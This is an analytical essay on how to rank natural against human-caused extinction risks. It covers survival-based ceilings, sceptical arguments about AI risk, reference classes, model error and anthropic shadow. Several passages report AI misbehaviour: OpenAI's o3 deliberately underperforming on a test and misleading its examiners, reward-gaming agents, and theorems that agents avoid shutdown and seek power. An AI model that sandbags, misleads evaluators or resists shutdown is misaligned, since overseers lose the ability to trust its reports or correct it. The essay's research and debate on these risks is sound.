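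Steinhardt estimated the risk of lesser catastrophes by counting past ones in Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, or about one every 50 years. Their frequency was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed, so ten times the death toll means a tenth of the frequency. He used this relationship, not a separate count, to estimate the rate of 10% catastrophes.

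| Outcome | Annual rate | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% of humanity killed, any cause | 2% | 86% |
| At least 10% of humanity killed, any cause | 0.2% | 18% |
| Natural extinction, using the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year | at most 0.0011% | at most 0.11% |

The century figures assume constant rates, which may be wrong. Steinhardt suspects that older records miss many events. He also notes that the world has been unusually calm since about 1960, and that better food production may have made famines permanently rarer. As a rough cross-check, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* counts two years out of 524 in which epidemics killed more than 10% of humanity, after an assumed correction for under-reporting.

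These rates also include catastrophes caused partly or wholly by people. Steinhardt's full list of fast events above 1%, including those before 1500, has eight famines, five wars and four epidemics, but no earthquakes or eruptions. Many of the famines came from bad weather, bad government or both. The list shows that huge losses of life are far more common than the extinction ceiling might suggest, but it doesn't show how many had natural causes.

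Extending Steinhardt's pattern to extinction would be just as wrong. At *r* = 100%, the 1/*r* rule gives a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. Humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate, so the rule must either fail for the worst events or depend on recent causes.

The gap between natural and human-caused risks can depend heavily on which outcome is compared. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate for a natural pandemic killing over a billion people by 2100 was 5%, against 10% for an engineered one. For extinction, the estimates were 0.05% and 2%. By these estimates, an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as a natural one to kill over a billion people, but 40 times as likely to cause human extinction.

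Which of these comparisons matters more depends partly on ethics. Ord and Bostrom think survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, so extinction is far worse in the long run. Baum is less sure they would. On the survey's figures, a natural pandemic that kills a billion people is 100 times as likely as one that kills everyone. If the smaller pandemic is 1% as bad as extinction, it adds as much to the expected harm.

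### How much of the risk is natural?

In reply to the argument about disease, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous, but say that people would then be responsible for most of the danger. In their example, a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction. Modern life would have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, so at least 93% of the present risk would not exist without it. With the tightest ceiling on the old risk, the multiplier is at least 870 and the human share is 99.9%.

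This does not make the disease less dangerous. The split is also somewhat arbitrary, because when two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them. Removing modern travel would cut the risk by 93%, while removing the germ would cut it by 100%.

Baum therefore has a good case for ignoring the distinction between natural and human-caused risks when deciding how to protect people, though not when drawing lessons from humanity's survival. Sturdier infrastructure and greater local self-sufficiency would help after many kinds of disaster, whatever their cause.

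The multiplier also shows what it would take to overturn Ord's ranking. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 9.5% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. For natural disease to be that dangerous, modern life must have multiplied the old extinction risk by at least 14 despite better medicine, and neither Baum nor Manheim shows that it has. But natural disease could match Ord's estimate for nuclear war even if modern life had not made it any worse, because that estimate is below both ceilings from the 200,000-year record.

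## The case that AI risk is being overrated

More than half of the human-caused risk in Ord's table comes from a single estimate, 10% for AI. Some specialists think that danger is overstated. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100.

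Many of the sceptical arguments that the tournament's teams recorded rest on past events, so they are only as good as the reference class of cases they use.

### No technology has done it before

People have invented many things that looked dangerous, and humanity has survived them all. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes this point furthest, arguing that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of a technology's extinction risk "ought to start from zero".

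The reference class of past inventions is small. Suppose nine earlier technologies had each carried a 5% chance of ending humanity. People would still have had a 63% chance of surviving all nine, so their survival would not show that the tenth was safe. Also, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero.

### Earlier alarms were false

Sceptics also point to failed predictions. Two members of one tournament team wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, partly because they thought his earlier predictions had been wrong.

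The record of false alarms is a good reason to discount an alarm that comes with no other evidence, even though that record is skewed. Some alarms turn out false because people act on them, and a record of extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. To see why the discount is reasonable, suppose 10 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and experts raise the alarm about 9 of those 10 and 297 of the 990 harmless ones. Then only 9 of the 306 alarms are justified, so an alarm raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 1% to 2.9%, which is still low.

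Past false alarms about other machines are a reason to discount new alarm about AI, but not the evidence behind it. Apollo Research caught OpenAI's o3 model deliberately doing badly in a test, and earlier needless worries do not weaken that finding. To dismiss it on those grounds, a sceptic would have to show that the earlier false alarms came from similar tests.

### AI has often been oversold

One tournament team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI as an example of bold claims that had not come true. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, could see why outsiders were unimpressed, since to them AI had been overhyped for 75 years and had always seemed about 30 years away. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises the possibility that people are repeating a mistake they made with calculators, when they saw one kind of thinking automated and expected the rest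 to follow soon.

A different reference class supports the opposite conclusion. In the 2022 round of a Hypermind forecasting contest, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on most of the benchmarks but overestimated it on the one related to safety. The calculator comparison also relied on the premise that only humans had managed original thought, but AI systems have since proved famous open theorems in mathematics.

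This argument is now the weakest sceptical one. Even at its strongest, it was about timing, and a 20-year delay would make only a modest difference to the risk over a century.

### Killing everyone is hard

The tournament's extinction threshold was 5,000 survivors, or one in 1.6 million of the eight billion people alive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to tribes with no outside contact. An AI system at war with governments might have no reason to hunt them down. Another team compared these people to raccoons, which such a system would also have no reason to exterminate.

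None of the past disasters in the reference class came close to killing everyone. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), thinks that estimates based on other threats are probably too low for AI, because it is difficult to kill every human by accident, as an earthquake would have to, while a system with goals could do it deliberately. Other forecasters pointed out that an AI might kill people without targeting them, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. Sceptics answered that inventing a weapon is much easier than making and spreading it, which takes laboratories, materials and usually other people's cooperation.

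The sceptics make the stronger case about extinction, at least for AI systems that still need human help. Their argument does much less to rule out a permanent loss of control. Depending on how he averages his reference classes, Freitas-Groff estimates a 0.03% to 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, but he expects AI to control 16% to 26% of the resources that humans now have.

### People would notice and respond

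In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Blake Richards and colleagues in Noema, made a longer version of this argument, based on an AI's dependence on people for electricity and computer chips. It said that an AI would need a fully automated economy to do without people, and that people could stop at many points on the way to building one.

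Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish between opportunities before and after a superintelligence exists. They doubt the later ones would help much, because a system far more capable than people could make money on financial markets and persuade people to do what it needed. Schmidt has since changed his mind and said in 2023 that AI does pose an existential risk, though he worried mainly about malicious use.

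This argument places AI in a reference class of dangers that developed slowly enough for people to react. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* denies that AI belongs there. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's calculations of its limits will be irrelevant.

Sceptics can fairly object that this reply assumes the power that they doubt AI will have. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, though written by someone worried about AI, concedes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover is difficult, an AI that wants power has to weigh the risk of failure.

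A risk estimate that depends on people responding to the danger also depends on them taking it seriously. If the risk is 1% because governments will act on early warnings, the 1% is not a reason for governments to ignore those warnings.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of runaway self-improvement. In October 2025, he told Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that the idea requires growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. When he challenges this, some defenders say they only meant that AI will keep improving, which Thorstad considers a different claim that needs its own argument. He acknowledges that other researchers have built models whose results conflict with his.

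David Thorstad has long argued that estimates of catastrophic risk are inflated. His blog series began with Ord's figure for climate change, and by *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (reposted by Grilo, 2023) it covered engineered pandemics. According to a *Summary* of his paper on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, leading models also put the benefit of reducing such risks many orders of magnitude too high. That argument affects how much to spend on reducing the risks, but not how likely they are.

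His main recent target is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and take it from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control, with catastrophic results.

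The argument depends on the last claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Worried researchers reply that training can give AI the wrong goals. Designers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another system, trained to open chests, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

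This shows that a model can describe what people want, but not that a more powerful one would do it. The o3 model also identified what its examiners were looking for, and it used that information to mislead them.

Thorstad then turns to a 2021 paper in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding being switched off. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in one of four states, each with a different value, and one of the states is "off". Shuffling the values at random gives "off" the highest value a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the possible agents would rather stay on.

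Thorstad in effect objects that this calculation uses the wrong reference class. It treats an AI as a random draw from every possible shuffle of its values, but nobody trains an AI by shuffling its values. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and not by chance. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but would not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

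The same method can produce the opposite result. If nine states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep replace "off", one of those nine has the highest value three quarters of the time. Most agents would then choose to count sheep, although their training has not changed.

These are strong objections to using the theorem as evidence of danger. But as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, Thorstad mainly argues that the claim that AI will seek power lacks support, not that it is false. Someone who accepts his objections should lower their estimate only to what it was before they accepted the failed arguments, and that may still be well above zero.

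Some people think even a low probability of disaster justifies caution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Thorstad told Haimes that donors are moving money to AI safety from charities that can save a life for about $5,000, so the case for moving it has to be strong. Richards and colleagues argue that fear of extinction distracts regulators from problems such as surveillance and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this, and the risk could be real even if fear of it is a distraction.

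### How far the answer moves

Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI and calculated what each suggests about the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Things people said could cause extinction, where estimates have some empirical basis | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
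| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% |
| Threatening new technologies | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| More capable species meeting less capable ones | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average is about 1,200 times the lowest. Some of these classes, such as faulty cars, are poor models for human extinction, and Freitas-Groff gives little credence to the extrapolation from AI incidents because so few of them have killed anyone.

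Choices within a class matter nearly as much. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Counting humans as the only case of a much more intelligent species therefore gives an extinction rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives 6.3%, and averaging over 450 primate species gives 0.11%. These calculations use the same extinctions and differ only in which species count as "more capable".

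The estimated extinction risk from a new technology depends on how one counts inventions. Freitas-Groff starts from a prior that allows any extinction rate between 0 and 100%. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2*n* + 2). His results of 5% and 0.6% correspond to counting nine broad categories of invention and 81 separate inventions, respectively. The formula gives 50% with no inventions at all, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior. He suggests treating his results as upper limits.

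With so many reference classes available, people can easily choose one after deciding on the answer. Someone worried about AI might pick the extinction of the mammoths, while a sceptic might pick past threats that came to nothing. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". One safeguard is to ask whether you would still use the class if it gave the opposite result. Freitas-Groff still thinks using reference classes is useful, because it shows what a high or low estimate relies on. For example, an estimate well above 10% is hard to reach from these averages without giving great weight to what humans did to other animals.

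AI's new features are better treated as reasons to adjust an estimate than as reasons to reject every base rate. Claiming that no base rate applies because AI is unprecedented is another way to avoid an unwelcome number. Nuclear weapons were also unprecedented in 1945. If novelty made every comparison worthless, it would also rule out the comparison with mammoths that people worried about AI often use. An estimate based on other extinction threats may be too low, because AI could pursue goals and asteroids cannot. But people design AI, and mammoths didn't design humans, so an estimate based on other species may be too high.

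### Combining reference classes

An analyst can average across several reference classes instead of choosing one, weighting each by how well it fits and reducing the weights of classes that overlap. It helps to set the weights before looking at the results.

Three of the classes in the table are known extinction threats (0.0054%), new technologies (3.94%) and more capable species (6.69%). If each has a weight of one third, the arithmetic average is 3.5%. Freitas-Groff also uses a geometric average of the odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying the three odds together, taking the cube root and converting back to a probability gives 0.54%.

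The two methods differ most in how they treat very small numbers. If the estimate from known threats were a thousand times lower, the arithmetic average would still be 3.5%, but the geometric average would fall tenfold to 0.05%. The arithmetic average is the right choice if each weight is the probability that a class is the correct guide. It also makes very low estimates hard to defend, because a sceptic who wants a result below 0.1% must give the species class a weight of less than 1.5%, even if every other class gives zero. The geometric average makes more sense as a compromise between several rough opinions, but one overconfidently low estimate can reduce it sharply.

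With Freitas-Groff's own weights, the average across all the classes is 3.8% by the first method and 0.03% by the second. Ord's estimate for all natural causes is about 0.005% over 50 years, so even the lower average is about six times his estimate. It would be about three times his estimate if superhuman AI had only a 50% chance of arriving in time. The lower average is also below the looser survival-based upper limit on natural risk (0.06% over 50 years).

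The combined figure is a prior, and evidence about actual AI systems should move it up or down. If a test result is twice as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't, the odds double and the probability rises from 3.5% to 6.8%. But the same evidence should not count twice. Someone who gave extra weight to the species class because AI can pursue goals should not also raise the final figure for that reason.

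## The case that the probabilities are too weak to rank

Freitas-Groff calculated an average extinction risk from AI of 3.8% by one method and 0.03% by another, using the same set of reference classes. Some researchers conclude that such figures do not belong in the same table as counts of asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting AI risk as research but object to governments using the forecasts to restrict AI, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification.

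### What supports each number

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory of how the hazard works. If neither is possible, the forecaster can only offer a judgement and point to a good track record.

Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting past impacts and calculating the effects of larger ones. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for AI, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

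The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%.

A reader commenting on the essay also pointed out that it is unclear what the AI risk "without any precautions" would be, because people build AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. The asteroid risk has a clear meaning because we can estimate it without including anything people might do to deflect one.

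### Why a good track record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's past accuracy is little help in judging their estimates of very small risks. Suppose two forecasters predict many events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. The two differ on only 1% of the events, and by less than one percentage point on each. A judge would therefore need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

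The result depends on the mix of questions. If every question were about a one-in-a-million event, the better forecaster would almost certainly lead after the first question, because the other would score slightly worse each time nothing happened. Judges could therefore test people on rare events, but they could not show that someone who is good at judging rare floods or lottery wins is also good at judging AI.

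Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI estimates are too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for policy, but someone who only wants to rank the risks has to consider errors in both directions.

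They make such judgements themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate of AI doom was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support that claim.

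Their view of AI's importance has since become clearer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which it also calls "normal" despite their huge effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. None of the paper's four theses depends on a probability of extinction. They want a range of defences against AI risks, above all a more resilient society, which fits their earlier advice to choose policies that would help even if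 the risk were negligible.

### Different methods for different hazards

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Every source they reviewed on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

| Hazard | Methods researchers have used |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | Past impacts, astronomical models, individual opinion |
| Supervolcanoes | Past eruptions |
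| Pandemics | Past outbreaks and accidents, influenza models, interviews with experts |
| Nuclear war | Past crises, diagrams of how a war could start, surveys, superforecasters |
| AI | Mainly surveys of experts |

Even estimates based on historical data can be unreliable. Two groups of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues rate this kind of modelling, which includes the usual method for supervolcanoes, as less rigorous than a survey of experts. They give their highest marks for rigour to large scientific models, such as those astronomers use for asteroids. The marks are informal, but they suggest that the strength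 of an estimate does not depend simply on whether the risk is natural or human-caused.

Baum replied that better methods generally take more work, and that people need a probability for only some decisions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agree that this trade-off exists, but think researchers could easily produce estimates that are both more rigorous and easier to make. Researchers could start by explaining their reasoning and saying how unsure they are, which many of the reviewed sources did not do.

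*The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives the example of switching off a light when leaving a room. This saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody needs to calculate its effect on global warming first. Nuclear power is harder to judge, because it reduces emissions but can help more countries build nuclear weapons. Restricting AI would also mean giving up benefits, possibly including protection against other catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for choices like the light switch, but people still need to compare risks when reducing one increases another.

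### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which affects even the best scientific estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only right if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

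The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Suppose the risk calculated in a report is 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
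| Argument sound | 0.999 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000000999 |
| Argument flawed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.000001001** |

The result is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity helps to heat it. The model can also be too simple even when the theory is right. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released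 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. People also make mistakes in arithmetic or units.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about 2 in a billion. A flaw in an argument that an activity is safe does not show that the activity is dangerous. For example, physicists calculated that a particle collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. When they corrected it, the upper limit on the chance fell even lower, to 1 in a trillion.

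Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it. They also accept that their argument could be wrong, but even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the original estimate of 1 in a billion at face value, the combined estimate would be about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times higher.

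### False precision

Many zeros or decimal places do not make a natural-risk figure trustworthy. Ord's table gives exploding stars a 1 in a billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and asteroids and comets 1 in a million. Suppose each calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong. If we treat both figures as extinction risks and use the looser survival ceiling of 0.11% per century as the worst case, the risks become about 1.1 in a million for stars and 2.1 in a million for asteroids and comets. The difference between them falls from a factor of a thousand to about two.

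Even published figures for asteroids, the best-measured hazard, can differ widely. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) derives a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an extinction-level impact from one source. Ord and colleagues cite about 1 in a billion a year for a large impact. The two figures may refer to different sizes of asteroid, but a reader who copied either into a ranking could not tell that from the number alone.

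In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird was surprised that Ord mentioned errors of only a factor of three, partly because Ord had helped develop the model-error argument. One commenter suggested that the factor came from rounding. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can change it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This limits the rounding error but gives no reason to think the unrounded number is right.

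Aird also noticed that the possible errors are lopsided, since the true risk from AI cannot be a hundred times Ord's 10%. Similarly, the model-error formula raises very low estimates but can greatly reduce a high one. If the argument for 10% has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the combined risk is about 5%.

### Zero and fifty-fifty

People who decide that a risk cannot be quantified often then treat it as zero. David Manheim encountered this when he asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Several disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time.

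A very wide range can have the same effect. According to Rowe and Beard, one study gave a 90% confidence interval of 0.001% to 7% for the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that chance stayed constant, the chance of such a war over a century would be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Rowe and Beard conclude that this uncertainty is no reason to ignore the risk, because researchers have not been able to rule out a chance as high as 7% a year.

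Treating an unknown risk as 50% gives inconsistent answers. If AI has a 50% chance of causing extinction in each of the next ten decades, the chance over the century is 99.9%. Someone who knows just as little could instead start with 50% for the whole century. The method also fails when there are more than two possible outcomes. AI might wipe people out, permanently take control from them or do neither, and these cannot each have a 50% chance.

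### Ranking by ranges

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that ranking risks does not require exact probabilities. Rowe and Beard note that policymakers setting priorities may only need to know which catastrophe is more likely. If the lowest plausible probability for one risk is above the highest plausible probability for another, the order is clear even if both estimates are very uncertain.

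Ord's estimate for AI is so far above his total for natural risks that moderate errors would not make their ranges overlap. His estimate for nuclear war is only ten times the natural total, so those ranges would overlap if each figure could be off by slightly more than a factor of three, which is almost exactly the margin of error he gives.

The survival record provides a better test. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival put a ceiling of 0.09% on natural extinction risk over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, or 0.56% on a more conservative estimate. The AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% is entirely above the lower ceiling but extends below the higher one. The superforecasters' range starts near zero, below both ceilings.

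These ranges only describe what the middle half of each group believed. A quarter of the AI experts gave figures below 0.25%, and the true risk could be lower than any of those figures. Ranking AI above nature by this test requires an argument that the AI risk is at least 0.09%, and a survey cannot provide one. The ceiling on natural risk could also be wrong, for instance because modern life has made people more vulnerable. If there is a 10% chance of that, and natural extinction risk would then be 1% per century, the looser ceiling of 0.11% per century rises to about 0.2%.

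Two risks can differ even if their ranges overlap. Suppose the AI risk this century is between 0.0001% and 10%, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. The table compares this assumption with two others, using 0.11% as the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction.

| Range for AI | Chance that the AI risk is above 0.11% | Average AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 10% | 39% | 0.87% |
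| 0.0000001% to 10% | 24% | 0.54% |
| 0.0001% to 1% | 24% | 0.11% |

With the range in the top row, the AI risk is probably below the natural ceiling, but its average is about eight times the ceiling because a few high possibilities pull it up. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages can mislead for this reason when estimates span several orders of magnitude. But someone deciding how much protection to buy should use the average, since it determines the expected number of deaths.

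Making the bottom of the range a thousand times lower reduces the average by less than half, while lowering the top from 10% to 1% cuts it by seven eighths. The ranking therefore depends mostly on whether a risk of several per cent is plausible, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no good evidence for claims of that kind. To avoid ranking AI above the looser natural ceiling, a sceptic needs a reason beyond the weakness of the evidence to consider such high values very unlikely.

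The same method cannot rank smaller catastrophes, because humanity's survival record puts no useful limit on their probability. It also cannot rank AI against engineered pandemics, because neither probability has a useful upper limit.

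## Whether our own survival hides the danger from nature

The upper limits on natural extinction risk depend on one observation, that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. But nobody could have observed our own extinction. If an eruption had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to calculate a limit. Some researchers therefore think that our survival is misleading evidence, and that nature could be much more dangerous than the past suggests.

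The worry resembles survivorship bias. Someone who tracks down ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them had a fatal heart attack in their first hundred years. This would be true however bad the diet was for their hearts, so it is not evidence that the diet is healthy.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this idea to fears about a particle collider at Brookhaven. Critics worried that its collisions could create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same. They also feared vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth was still here. Tegmark and Bostrom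 thought this reply was falsely reassuring. Even if some catastrophe typically destroyed each region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask about it would be in a region that had escaped so far.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to asteroids, supereruptions, exploding stars and solar flares. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. The term also refers to the claim that these missing cases bias risk estimates downwards. Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if it is uncertain enough, and if researchers estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth.

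Nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to look for it. A plot of known craters by size and age has a gap where large, recent ones would be. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that anyone who treats this gap as evidence that such impacts are rare will underestimate the risk.

### The factor of 5.5

"Anthropic Shadow" uses an eruption like Toba's as its main example. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one during a million years of human evolution, and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption and would all still be inhabited. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past. Their inhabitants would see an average frequency of 1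 in 11, while the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by this share gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. For rare eruptions it approaches 1/Q, which is ten in this example, and it grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past. In that case, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

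Ćirković's earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), argues that our existence may also have required some catastrophes. Only an asteroid within a certain range of sizes could have wiped out the dinosaurs and still allowed humans to evolve. A smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs, and a larger one might have killed our ancestors too.

The idea has spread widely. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, the reference entry *Anthropic shadow* presents the bias as an established fact. The arithmetic behind the 5.5 is correct, but critics dispute whether someone who finds eruptions in one period out of 11 should multiply that frequency by 5.5.

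### Evidence that avoids the problem

Researchers can avoid this dispute by looking at places whose destruction would not have killed us. As Tegmark and Bostrom note, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Ord and colleagues describe a similar check on strangelets. Stray strangelets should end up inside newly forming stars, so the rate at which stars explode limits how common they can be.

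This approach also works for some better-known hazards, since astronomers can count asteroids near the Earth and watch other galaxies for exploding stars. The Moon preserves its craters much better than the Earth does, but Ćirković and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet date enough of them precisely, and that most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 3.9 billion years ago. Supereruptions have no comparable record outside the Earth.

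Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light that could reveal it. Tegmark and Bostrom solve this using the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. A planet that forms late needs its region of space to stay intact for longer. Suppose vacuum decay strikes a given region once every billion years on average. A region would then be 60 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as at 9.1 billion, so most observers should live on planets that formed early.

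Tegmark and Bostrom combine this reasoning with a model of when habitable planets form. They rule out an average interval between catastrophes shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and one shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

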